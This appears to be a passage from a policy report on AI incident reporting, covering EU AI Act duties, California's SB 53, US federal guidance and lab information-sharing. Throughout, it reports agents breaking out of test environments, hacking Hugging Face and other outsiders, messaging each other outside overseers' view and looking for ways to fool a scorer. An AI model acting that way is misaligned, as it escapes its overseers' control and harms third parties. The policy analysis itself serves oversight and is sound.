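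In this model, a large enough reward for public warnings makes an accident more likely than if nobody could publish warnings at all. More laboratories publish, but the rival speeds up each time one does. Officials who judged the policy by the number of reports would wrongly conclude that it was working.

The real-world evidence for such a reaction is suggestive at best. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing", so he clearly saw a competitive message in it. But Ding concedes that it is impossible to tell from public records whether the warning changed OpenAI's release schedule. The announcement also included test results, so rivals could learn about the model's abilities directly instead of inferring them. OpenAI says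 it began work on Navier–Stokes, a famous mathematical problem, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. That is a better example of a company reacting to a rival's progress, but it has nothing to do with safety.

### Why governments hold back

Governments have their own version of c and k, and national security tends to make both larger. The best-developed account comes from the study of arms control. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the problem of inspections keeps states spending heavily on weapons, even when a deal to limit them would leave both sides richer. The usual explanation is that states fear cheating, which inspectors could in principle catch. But inspections must reveal enough to show that a state is complying without revealing so much that the other side gains a military advantage. This transparency–security trade-off prevents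 a deal when no level of inspection can do both.

Coe and Vaynman argue that states could always reach an arms control deal, however strong the temptation to cheat, if inspections revealed nothing except whether each side was complying. Iraq is their starkest example of inspections that threatened to reveal more. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections, because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use the findings to help overthrow it. The inspections therefore never reassured anyone, which contributed to the war of 2003. Between the world wars, by contrast, the great powers limited large warships because spies could count them without entering shipyards.

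A promise to report AI incidents raises the same difficulty. One government can send another a single warning without revealing much. Proving that it has reported every serious incident is harder, because the other side would want to see test logs and monitoring records, which also show what the models can do. Coe and Vaynman describe such extra secrets as "colocated" with the thing under inspection. The more of these secrets there are, the harder it is to prove compliance without exposing them.

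Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, compared 24 military technologies and found agreements rarest when outsiders could not easily tell military from civilian use and the technology was widespread in the economy and armed forces. They expect AI to meet both conditions, which puts it in what they call the "dead zone" for arms control. They suggest getting around this by making agreements about behaviour instead of capabilities. Incident notification seems well suited to this approach, because if an AI agent breaks into a foreign server, the victim can examine the server without inspecting the model. The drawback, which Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge about their proposal in general, is that the evidence appears only after the damage is done.

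Competition between states also makes k larger. A government that counts every gain for its rival as an equal loss for itself has a k of 1, so no exchange of reports is worth having, even if reporting is free. Scholars of international relations call this a concern with relative gains. Few governments think this way about everything. The United States and China would presumably both want to hear about a rogue agent in a hospital network, but either might hesitate to explain how its most advanced model had escaped containment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that countries may be less willing to accept safety measures that slow them down if they think others are not doing the same.

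Governments may also stay silent to protect their intelligence sources. If a government learned about a foreign laboratory's accident by intercepting messages, a warning could reveal the interception and end it. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar dilemma in arms control, where publishing evidence of cheating can make the next violation harder to detect. Governments have even more reason to stay silent about incidents inside their own military or intelligence systems, because a report would reveal what those systems were doing.

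A government may also fear that its accident will look like an attack. An agent that steals credentials and copies files leaves much the same traces as a state's hackers. If the government admits the accident, it confirms where the intrusion came from and then has to persuade the victim that nobody ordered it. Even Australia, an American ally, reacted angrily to the Medicare intrusion, and a Chinese ministry might not have accepted OpenAI's explanation at all. Silence is also risky, because the same explanation sounds much worse from a government that has already been caught. Early notice is therefore probably safer when the victim is likely to trace the intrusion, and governments are most tempted to say nothing when the victim is unlikely to trace it.

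The costs need not involve security. Countries that report disease outbreaks promptly can lose trade as a result.

McGregor thinks politics explains much of why governments collect so little information about AI incidents. Governments have long collected and shared data on software vulnerabilities, and most people accept that this benefits both companies and the public. Data on harm can increase powerful companies' legal liability, so they have more reason to resist its collection. He recommends that governments start with AI security incidents and add other kinds later. This is practical, but it would at first exclude cases such as a chatbot encouraging a teenager to harm himself.

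### Information that costs little to share

Some safety information has very little competitive value, so it shouldn't all be treated like the design of a new model. For example, a competitor that heard that Anthropic's supposedly sealed tests were connected to the internet could check its own test environments, but would learn nothing about how to build a better model.

One way to recognise such information, based on Ding's model, is to ask whether a company well behind the leaders would be just as likely to find the same problem. In his example, 70% of laboratories with evidence of the hazard are advanced, and the rival speeds up if it thinks there is more than a 60% chance that the laboratory giving the warning is advanced. If the evidence were equally common among laggards and only half of the laboratories holding it were advanced, a warning would not make the rival speed up. Any company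 could accidentally give a made-up test target the name of a real website, and Anthropic and OpenAI both reported that mistake. A model that finds serious flaws in widely used software is much stronger evidence of a lead.

How much a company must disclose also depends on what the recipient needs in order to act. In June, OpenAI could have warned other developers to look for agents leaving messages on internal services. That warning would have needed no transcripts, model names or account of the training. The transcripts would have revealed far more. Many incidents can probably be split this way, into a short warning that reveals little and a full explanation that is harder to share.

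A company has much less to lose by releasing details of a flaw after repairing it, but others with the same flaw stay exposed in the meantime. A sensible compromise is to warn them privately at once and publish the details later.

Outsiders can test some of these judgements after the fact. Ding proposes comparing a rival's actions after a warning with its earlier plans for computing power and releases, and distinguishing faster research from purely defensive steps. If rivals never change their research schedules after warnings about faulty test environments, companies will struggle to argue that such warnings help competitors.

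When a competitor's accident would hurt the company holding the data too, k can fall below zero, in which case that company should share even if it expects nothing in return. In the game with c at 3, a company gains from reporting unilaterally if it gets back more than 60% of the benefit to the recipient. With c at 1, the threshold is 20%. Warnings about a failure that could discredit the whole industry, or spread from one country's networks to another's, may well exceed the 20% threshold.

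A report that is of little use to competitors can still expose a company to legal claims. News that a company left a test environment connected to the internet is almost worthless to a rival trying to catch up, but it could be very useful to the lawyers of an organisation whose database the model entered. Legal protection is likely to do more to encourage companies to share such information than any promise by competitors not to exploit it.

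## Europe's duty to report serious incidents

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires some companies to report serious incidents. It sets one duty for AI systems in sensitive uses and another for the most capable general-purpose models. Both use the same definition of "serious incident", but the reports go to different authorities, and only the duty for general-purpose models has had much practical effect so far.

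### The two duties

Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. If such a system causes a serious incident, the provider must tell the market surveillance authority of the member state where it happened. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident, or finds this reasonably likely, and at most 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit falls to 10 days for a death and 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that the provider may submit an incomplete report first and a full one later. OpenAI said it made Australia wait because it wanted to finish investigating first, which would be a weak reason for delay under such a rule.

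Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations falls into this category. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the requirement that providers "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" what they know about serious incidents, along with possible corrective measures. They must send reports to the Commission's AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities.

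The European Commission expected Article 73 to apply from August 2026. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and introduced what the Commission calls "extended timelines". *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the duty to assess how high-risk systems affect fundamental rights now starts on 2 December 2027. Article 73 depends on the same high-risk category, so companies will probably file few reports under it before then.

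The dates for general-purpose models did not change. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2025 as the start of the obligations and 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement. The AI Office began enforcing the obligations on schedule.

### What counts as serious

An incident is serious if an AI system's malfunction, or an incident involving the system, leads directly or indirectly to one of four kinds of harm, which DLA Piper (2025) sets out:

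- a person's death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations in EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

These are close to the OECD's four groups, but "serious" and "irreversible" set a much higher threshold. Read literally, they would exclude a power cut that engineers repair by the evening, however many people it affected. DLA Piper, another law firm, notes that the Act leaves many of the terms vague or undefined and that industry has complained about this. Under the Commission's draft guidance, the factors for property are how significant the damaged property is and whether the damage is permanent. For the environment, the guidance draws on older directives that presume long-lasting or irreversible damage. The guidance concerns Article 73, but both duties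 use the same definition, so it is a reasonable clue to how the Commission would read Article 55.

Article 55 does not specify a deadline in days. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets deadlines for companies that sign it, as OpenAI did. Companies may refuse to sign and show that they comply with the Act in another way. The Code's deadlines run from when a company becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident.

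| What happened | Days until the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of the model itself | 5 |
| Death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 |

ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that the two-day limit applies even if a company has no proof, only reasonable grounds to suspect its model.

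According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), a report must include a timeline, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model's part in it, the corrective actions and a root cause analysis. The company then sends updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. It must also look for incidents in press reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other outsiders a way to report them. Those outside sources might well reveal agents posting on a public wiki, but they would not have helped with the false tip to the Philadelphia police, because the evidence was in Anthropic's own logs.

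Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, observes that the Code mentions near misses three times but the Act never does. Under the Code, a near miss can require a company to reassess its safety framework or update the model report it gives the AI Office. Regulators may therefore hear of a near miss indirectly, but the company has no duty to report the event itself. The messages that OpenAI's agents left one another in May would probably have counted as a near miss that OpenAI did not have to report.

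Signatories to the Code also recognise that "reporting of a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing". This should make lawyers a little less nervous about filing. But it is much weaker than a safe harbour, because it doesn't stop the Commission from fining the company or an injured person from suing it.

### Whether the Hugging Face breach qualified

The break-in did not kill or injure anyone, so the first kind of harm doesn't apply. The critical infrastructure category probably doesn't apply either. Even if a platform for sharing AI models counts as critical, someone would have to show that the agents disrupted it irreversibly, and Hugging Face had already replaced some of the stolen credentials by the time OpenAI contacted it.

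The fundamental rights criterion could cover more of these incidents, because EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right. But all that is known to have been taken from Hugging Face is four private code repositories, and *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) says that most of the reported rogue attacks exposed no personal data. Anthropic's worst case could be more likely to qualify if the database its model reached held personal data.

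The remaining type of harm is harm to property. Hugging Face spent time and money dealing with the break-in, but copying a file leaves the original in place, and the clean-up seems to have worked. The draft guidance considers how significant and permanent the harm is, so the case for serious harm is weak.

Under the Act's wording, the breach probably was not a serious incident, but the Commission reads the term more broadly. Fischer and Presta report that the Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models include cybersecurity breaches, though the guidelines aren't binding. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* also counts cyberattacks among the serious incidents that the Code covers. OpenAI had signed the Code, so it had committed to report the breach to the AI Office within five days of realising that its agents were involved, or by around 25 July. Staying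 silent would have broken that commitment, but OpenAI might still have persuaded a court that it had broken no law.

Fischer and Presta cite an article on the legal site Lawfare for the view that the definition arguably leaves the breach out. But that article, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026), concludes that the breach was reportable and that future incidents may not be. Each position makes sense under one of the two definitions, since the four harms alone probably exclude the breach and the Commission's reading includes it. The German wiki episode is hard to fit under either definition.

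A more basic objection is that the Act may not apply to OpenAI's test at all. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, points out that Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and that Article 55 binds providers of models already on the market. Because the main model in the breach was unreleased and the test was internal, Küsters concludes that the incident likely falls outside the reporting duty.

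Several points weaken this argument. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes only one of the two models the agents ran on as unreleased. The other, GPT-5.6 Sol, is harder to call a research project. Recital 115, in the Act's explanatory preamble, also suggests wider coverage, since it applies the duty when "the development or use of the model" causes a serious incident (ai-act-law.eu). A recital helps courts interpret an article but cannot override one. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may still cover models a company never releases. Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, although this would be hard to apply to a test that OpenAI meant to keep sealed.

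Sol's involvement is probably the best argument for covering this breach, but that argument would not apply to a case where every agent ran on an unreleased model. As Küsters says, the most demanding tests of a model's abilities come before release, so a broad exemption would remove the duty at the stage when companies most often switch safeguards off.

### Enforcement since August 2026

OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face breach. It also filed a serious incident report about the German wiki, as Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed on 7 September. Regnier said such reports were "not just a tick-box" and that companies had to be precise about the measures they planned. According to Hennis, neither the Commission nor OpenAI has said when the wiki report arrived, and the Commission hasn't said which article it came under.

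The wiki filing may not show that companies will report more than the law demands. Outside researchers had published their findings three days before the Commission's confirmation. If OpenAI filed after they published, it was telling the Commission about something already in the news.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that they were titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv that the Commission was asking how developers prevent model theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release (*L'UE demande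 aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). She would not say which companies received the questions. A separate batch of requests, sent to more than 30 companies, concerned copyright.

These early requests were about general safety practice. By 9 October the Commission was also asking OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks themselves, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The European Commission says its scientific panel held a special meeting that day on incidents in which developers lost control of models. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged these documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

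That report, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), described the EU as "investigating" the two companies, and Fischer and Presta later wrote that the AI Office had opened an investigation. This is accurate only in the loose sense that officials were looking into the matter, since the Commission had opened no formal proceedings as of 6 December 2026. A Commission spokesperson said in early December that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that, according to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission is preparing formal proceedings that could open in December or January.

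The sources suggest that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission could then act without first proving that anyone was required to report them. It would still have to overcome the research exemption, and legal experts doubt that it can.

If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another and then fine it for failing to answer. It can also evaluate models itself, order specific measures and fine a company up to 3% of its annual turnover for breaking the rules. The chance of escaping detection weakens this deterrent. With a 20% chance of detection, as in the sharing game, a company that hides an incident faces an expected fine of at most 0.6% of turnover. If it also thinks it has an even chance of convincing a court that the incident fell outside the definition, the expected fine drops to at most 0.3%. That is still a large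 sum for a large developer, but lawsuits and lost customers could easily cost more.

The AI Office has taken some steps that could make detection more likely. Mätzler mentions a complaint tool, a channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on other firms' models. An employee who knew about the Medicare intrusion in August, for instance, could have reported it through the whistleblower channel.

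### Where a report can travel

EU rules get incident information to Brussels more reliably than to member states. A national authority that receives an Article 73 report must notify the Commission immediately. Article 55 reports go first to the AI Office and to member states only "as appropriate", so a country whose companies are exposed has no automatic right to see them.

Other developers have no right to see it either. Article 78 requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, which includes much of what an engineer would find useful in an incident report. The same article leaves authorities free to exchange information and issue warnings, including across borders. The AI Office could therefore have sent every developer a short warning in July without mentioning OpenAI, though it has no obligation to do so.

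Governments outside the EU depend on Article 78(5) for confidential information. Arnold and Llerena explain that it allows the Commission and member states to share such information with countries that have signed confidentiality agreements with them. They urge the United States to arrange an agreement, since the AI Office may soon hold information about American companies that American officials lack.

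If OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion on 15 August, and the Code's limit for cyberattacks applied, it would have had to report to the AI Office by 20 August, three weeks before Services Australia got its email. But the deadline would have helped Australia only if the AI Office had passed the information on, either as a general warning or under an agreement of this kind. Article 55 does not require a company to tell the victim or the victim's government.

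### Companies investigating themselves

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* criticises the European rules for not requiring an independent investigation, and says that current regimes in general do not reliably turn incidents into safety improvements across the industry. Under both duties, the company that caused the incident investigates it and writes the report. It therefore has good reason to describe the technical fault thoroughly but say little about management failures, such as a manager ignoring an alarm. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, similarly objects that the Act's toughest obligations rest on companies' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

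GovAI also argues that the public learned of the recent incidents from researchers, victims, evaluators and the companies' own announcements, even though reporting laws already existed. This is weak evidence that the laws are failing, because reports to the AI Office are confidential and the public would not have seen them even if every company had filed on time. The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in November are a better sign of trouble. Among other things, it asked how many incidents there had been and where the EU was affected. If the reporting system had been working, the Commission should have known most of this already.

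The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes an early warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns and holds providers accountable. These aims are more modest than those of the Commission's critics, and neither strictly requires an outside investigator for each incident. A regulator can compare companies' reports itself and demand more detail when a report seems incomplete.

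So far the AI Office has been slower than the voluntary investigation but has asked about more. The METR and Redwood investigators published their findings on 26 August, two days after the Office sent its first requests. Almost five months after the breach, the Office was still reading written answers. It has asked how the companies changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices after the incidents, whereas OpenAI's terms excluded its safeguards and repair plans from the outside investigation. Article 78 also protects the confidential parts of the companies' answers, so other developers may learn little from them unless the Commission publishes its findings.

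## American state laws and federal guidance

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act's reporting duties. California requires companies to report a short list of very serious events, and New York and Illinois will do the same from the start of 2027. Federal agencies have published much broader guidance, but it is voluntary. In late November 2026, Fischer and Presta wrote that no federal law clearly required companies to report agent breakouts, and that no breakout had clearly met the states' threshold.

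### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to *California SB 53* in AGORA, a database of AI laws. Its reporting duty applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, describes the law as a way to gather evidence. Lawmakers may lock in bad rules if they act early, but may act too late if they wait. California therefore leaves risk management largely to the companies but requires them to disclose what they are doing, so that officials can check it.

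The California Legislature's *SB 53* lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", the category that companies must report:

- someone accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury
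- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

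The company must tell the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering an incident. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report need only give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. A European report also needs a root cause analysis.

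Reports are exempt from California's public records law. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, notes that the Office or the state attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The list does not include victims, rival developers or foreign governments. Even if the Medicare intrusion had qualified, the Australian government would probably have depended on the US government to tell it.

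The attorney general can sue a large developer, one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, for up to $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no such penalty. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum fine per violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue, compared with 3% of turnover under the EU's rules. If the chance of detection is 20%, as in the sharing game, the expected fine for hiding an incident is at most $200,000.

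### Why the Hugging Face breach did not count

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California officials said the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The law's definition makes the reason fairly clear.

| Kind of incident | What fits the breach | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Interference with model weights | Agents copied private code repositories | Known access to a frontier model's weights; death or injury |
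| Catastrophic harm | Agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control | Agents got past OpenAI's limits and attacked another company | Death or injury |
| Deception of the developer | Agents passed messages through a service meant for software and looked for ways to fool the scorer | Probably, evidence of materially increased catastrophic risk |

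Loss of control is the most natural description of the breach, which fails that part of the definition only because nobody was hurt. Agents that break into servers rarely injure anyone directly, so the same requirement would also exclude the other breakouts of 2026.

Deception is the hardest category to judge. OpenAI could not easily rely on the exception for tests, because it had designed its exercises to measure hacking ability, not to provoke deception. It could argue that an automated scorer measures an agent's performance and is neither a control nor a monitor, and that fooling a scorer is weak evidence about the risk of catastrophe. Both arguments are reasonable, and OpenAI is the first to judge them because it decides whether to file.

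Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 as a state senator, thinks California should have kept to an earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have required a report within 72 hours if, for example, a model acted without a user's request in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face breach would have been much more likely to qualify under SB 1047 than under SB 53, because SB 1047 did not require anyone to have been hurt.

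OpenAI also wanted a stronger law, according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026). When the article appeared on 22 August, the company had probably known about the Medicare intrusion for about a week and had not told Australia. OpenAI may well have sincerely supported stronger rules, but it could have disclosed the intrusion without waiting for them.

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that a lack of safeguards had led to the hack (LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026)). The state can therefore sue over an incident that falls below its own reporting threshold. Bonta's office also enforces SB 53 and can pass on the reports filed under it, so a cautious lawyer would assume that a future opponent might read any report.

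### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use essentially the same definition as California but cut the reporting deadline to 72 hours, as Fischer and Presta explain. New York's legislature had first passed a version with a broader trigger, much like the one in SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's. Her office said the law allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

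The 72-hour deadline would improve on California's 15 days for any incident that qualified. Neither deadline would have applied to the Medicare intrusion, because it injured nobody. If it had qualified, and if OpenAI found it on 15 August, the 72 hours would have run out on 18 August and the 15 days on 30 August, both before Australia got its email on 10 September.

Sharing one definition lets a company prepare much the same report for all three states, but an incident that California's law doesn't cover will usually fall outside the other two laws as well.

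### The White House's demands

Federal interest in AI incidents began with emergency planning. The administration's AI Action Plan, quoted in *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), called for adding AI to existing incident response plans to minimize the damage a failure would do to critical services. After the summer's breakouts, the White House turned to the developers.

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the Accord on Super Intelligence at the White House. The same day, President Trump issued an executive order making "super intelligence" the standard term for AI across federal agencies (The News International, *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'*, 2026). The Accord is voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms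 as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies promised four layers of oversight through internal controls, internal and external audits, and board scrutiny.

Better supervision could help companies notice incidents sooner, which matters when an intrusion can go unseen for months, but it doesn't ensure that anyone else hears about them. An outside auditor might find an incident that management had missed, but the victim would benefit only if the auditor or the company disclosed it. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering giving the Accord legal force.

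In October, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately report any incident involving their models and quickly repair the damage. According to Hoefer, the task force held its first formal meeting within days and asked Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, to design a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials.

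No federal statute clearly backs the demand, although "must" sounds like a legal duty. Still, a company that hopes for federal contracts may not feel free to refuse. The administration appears not to have published Michael's process by early December. Before giving a candid account, a developer would want to know whether prosecutors could see it and whether a military department could use it for anything besides safety.

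### What the October guidance covers

On 16 October, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight, from a cybersecurity incident. A control incident originates with an AI system, while a cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its information. In July, the same attack involved a control incident at OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident at Hugging Face. An agent could also cause a control incident without hacking, by making an unauthorised payment or moving machinery without permission.

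The agent's actions must also be "uninstructed". If an attacker hides a command in a web page, and an agent that reads the page obeys it by sending out confidential files, the agencies would not treat this as primarily a control incident, because the agent was following an instruction, though a hostile one. The distinction is sensible for research, since the two failures need different remedies. But a company may have to examine its logs for days to tell which failure occurred, so it would be a mistake to delay a warning until the classification is certain.

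The agencies also want reports of control near misses, because these can expose weak safeguards before anything worse happens. It is less clear how serious a control incident must be to qualify, since the word "significant" leaves a lot to the company's judgement. The agencies list severity scores as future work.

The agencies have not described control incidents consistently either. In announcing the guidance, NSA (2026) says that they involve actions "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent". The joint definition does not require an effect on an outside party, and it depends on limits set by the operator, who may not be the user. A company relying on the NSA's version could leave out the messages that OpenAI's agents exchanged in May.

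Several of the practices address weaknesses that became clear over the summer. The guidance says companies should restrict the channels through which agents can communicate and give outsiders a way to report incidents to them. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, adds that senior executives should take part in decisions to pause or restart a project, after hearing about the risks. The guidance also warns against relying solely on AI systems to monitor agents. That would be a substantial change for leading developers. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that they relied almost entirely on AI for this monitoring because of the volume of data.

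After an incident, a company should preserve the evidence, reconstruct what its agents did, find the root cause and write an after-action report. It should strengthen its controls before resuming work. Hoefer notes that the guidance also calls for tamper-resistant logs, which seem especially important when an agent may have gained administrator control of the system that stores them.

The last three of the ten practices cover coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. Companies can use voluntary channels to report incidents and near misses to NIST, the NSA and CISA. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. That is a little unfair, since one of the practices concerns victims directly, but they have no right to insist that a developer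 follow it.

### Narrow duties and broad advice

There is a reasonable case for combining narrow laws with broad guidance. The phrase "significant uninstructed actions" would be too vague a basis for fines, because two honest engineers could disagree about whether an event qualified. That vagueness does little harm in voluntary guidance, and it lets companies report events that nobody thought to list.

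A broad reporting duty could also bury the important reports, as the Frontier Model Forum fears. According to Johnson, many researchers at the leading developers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer. If every report carried a risk of penalties, companies might also have lawyers cut each one down to the legal minimum. Voluntary reports can be fuller, at least when the company wants help.

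Guidance is also easier to revise. The October document is version 1.0, and the agencies expect its details to change as new technical solutions appear. They published it three months after the Hugging Face breach, whereas New York and Illinois will begin 2027 with a definition that California wrote before any of these incidents.

The objections seem stronger the more the aim is to warn people. Healey argues in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (2026) that cyber reporting rules need to follow from the public purposes they serve. The state laws can alert officials to a catastrophe, and the guidance can help engineers learn from smaller failures. Neither guarantees that a hospital or government agency will promptly learn that someone else's AI agent has been inside its network.

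The possible number of escapes is another argument against voluntary reporting. If there were hundreds, companies have publicly acknowledged only a small fraction of them. Officials could handle the volume by requiring a few lines about each minor incident and a full account only of the serious ones. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised annual summaries of critical safety incidents, which may show how much the state's present reporting threshold misses. The first summary could contain no incidents, even though it would follow a year in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta got into outsiders' systems.

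An injured person or a state attorney general can still sue a company that reports voluntarily, and the three agencies cannot stop them. A company that follows the guidance carefully will have a more detailed record of its own mistakes to hand over than a less careful competitor. GovAI therefore recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage early, candid reports, alongside a broader duty that would specify which data developers must keep.

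Congress has already combined a duty to report with legal protection for the reports, in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. The Act requires companies in critical sectors to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours, but it keeps the reports out of evidence in court and limits how regulators can use them. An injured person can still bring a case using the underlying facts and ordinary business records.

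That law would not close the gap for AI, because the duty to report falls on the organisation that suffers the incident. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered had not noticed, so they would have had nothing to report until Anthropic contacted them. Defenders of voluntary guidance can also point to the law's delays. Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that the rule needed to put the duty into effect was still awaiting White House review in November 2026, more than four years after Congress passed the law.

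SB 53 also allows California to connect the two systems by designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The Office of Emergency Services may do this if the document is meant to address catastrophic risk and has reporting standards at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead, and failing to meet that standard would violate California law. The October guidance might qualify, or Michael's process might once it exists. But a company has little reason to swap a narrow duty for a broader one unless following the federal standard brings legal protection, which only Congress could provide in full.

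Congress has shown some interest. *Upheaval, Action, Leadership* (Leiserson, 2026), testimony to two House subcommittees published in early December, called for congressional leadership on AI-enabled cyber risk. A federal reporting law could pre-empt (override) the state laws. Trump's executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. For now, the binding duties are still those in state law.

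## What AI companies share with rivals, evaluators and the public

The European and American reporting laws do not require AI companies to warn competitors about incidents. The largest American developers have a private channel for such warnings, and companies also share some of what they know with outside evaluators and the public. Companies mostly decide for themselves what to share, and they can often cite antitrust law or user privacy as a reason to withhold information.

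### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The agreement that the Frontier Model Forum's six members signed in March 2025 covers three kinds of information. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* gives examples of each:

- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards)
- threats to models, including who might try to steal or manipulate them, and how
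- "capabilities of concern", such as helping to develop biological weapons, hacking, and acting autonomously

Jailbreaks are the easiest case for sharing between rivals. Suppose Google finds a phrasing that gets its model to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen, and tells Anthropic. Anthropic can try the phrasing on Claude, block it, and generate similar examples to train Claude to refuse. These are among the nine uses that the Frontier Model Forum permits. Anthropic could not use the material to improve Claude's biology skills. That restriction should make companies less afraid of helping a rival, but it would be hard to enforce against an engineer who reads about a competitor's new capability and remembers it when planning the next model.

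Agent breakouts fit the three categories less well. A model's skill at breaking into servers is a capability of concern. But a test environment left connected to the internet is a flaw in the test, not the model, and the threats category covers attacks on models, not by them. Members could probably share such a mistake anyway, though no category clearly covers it.

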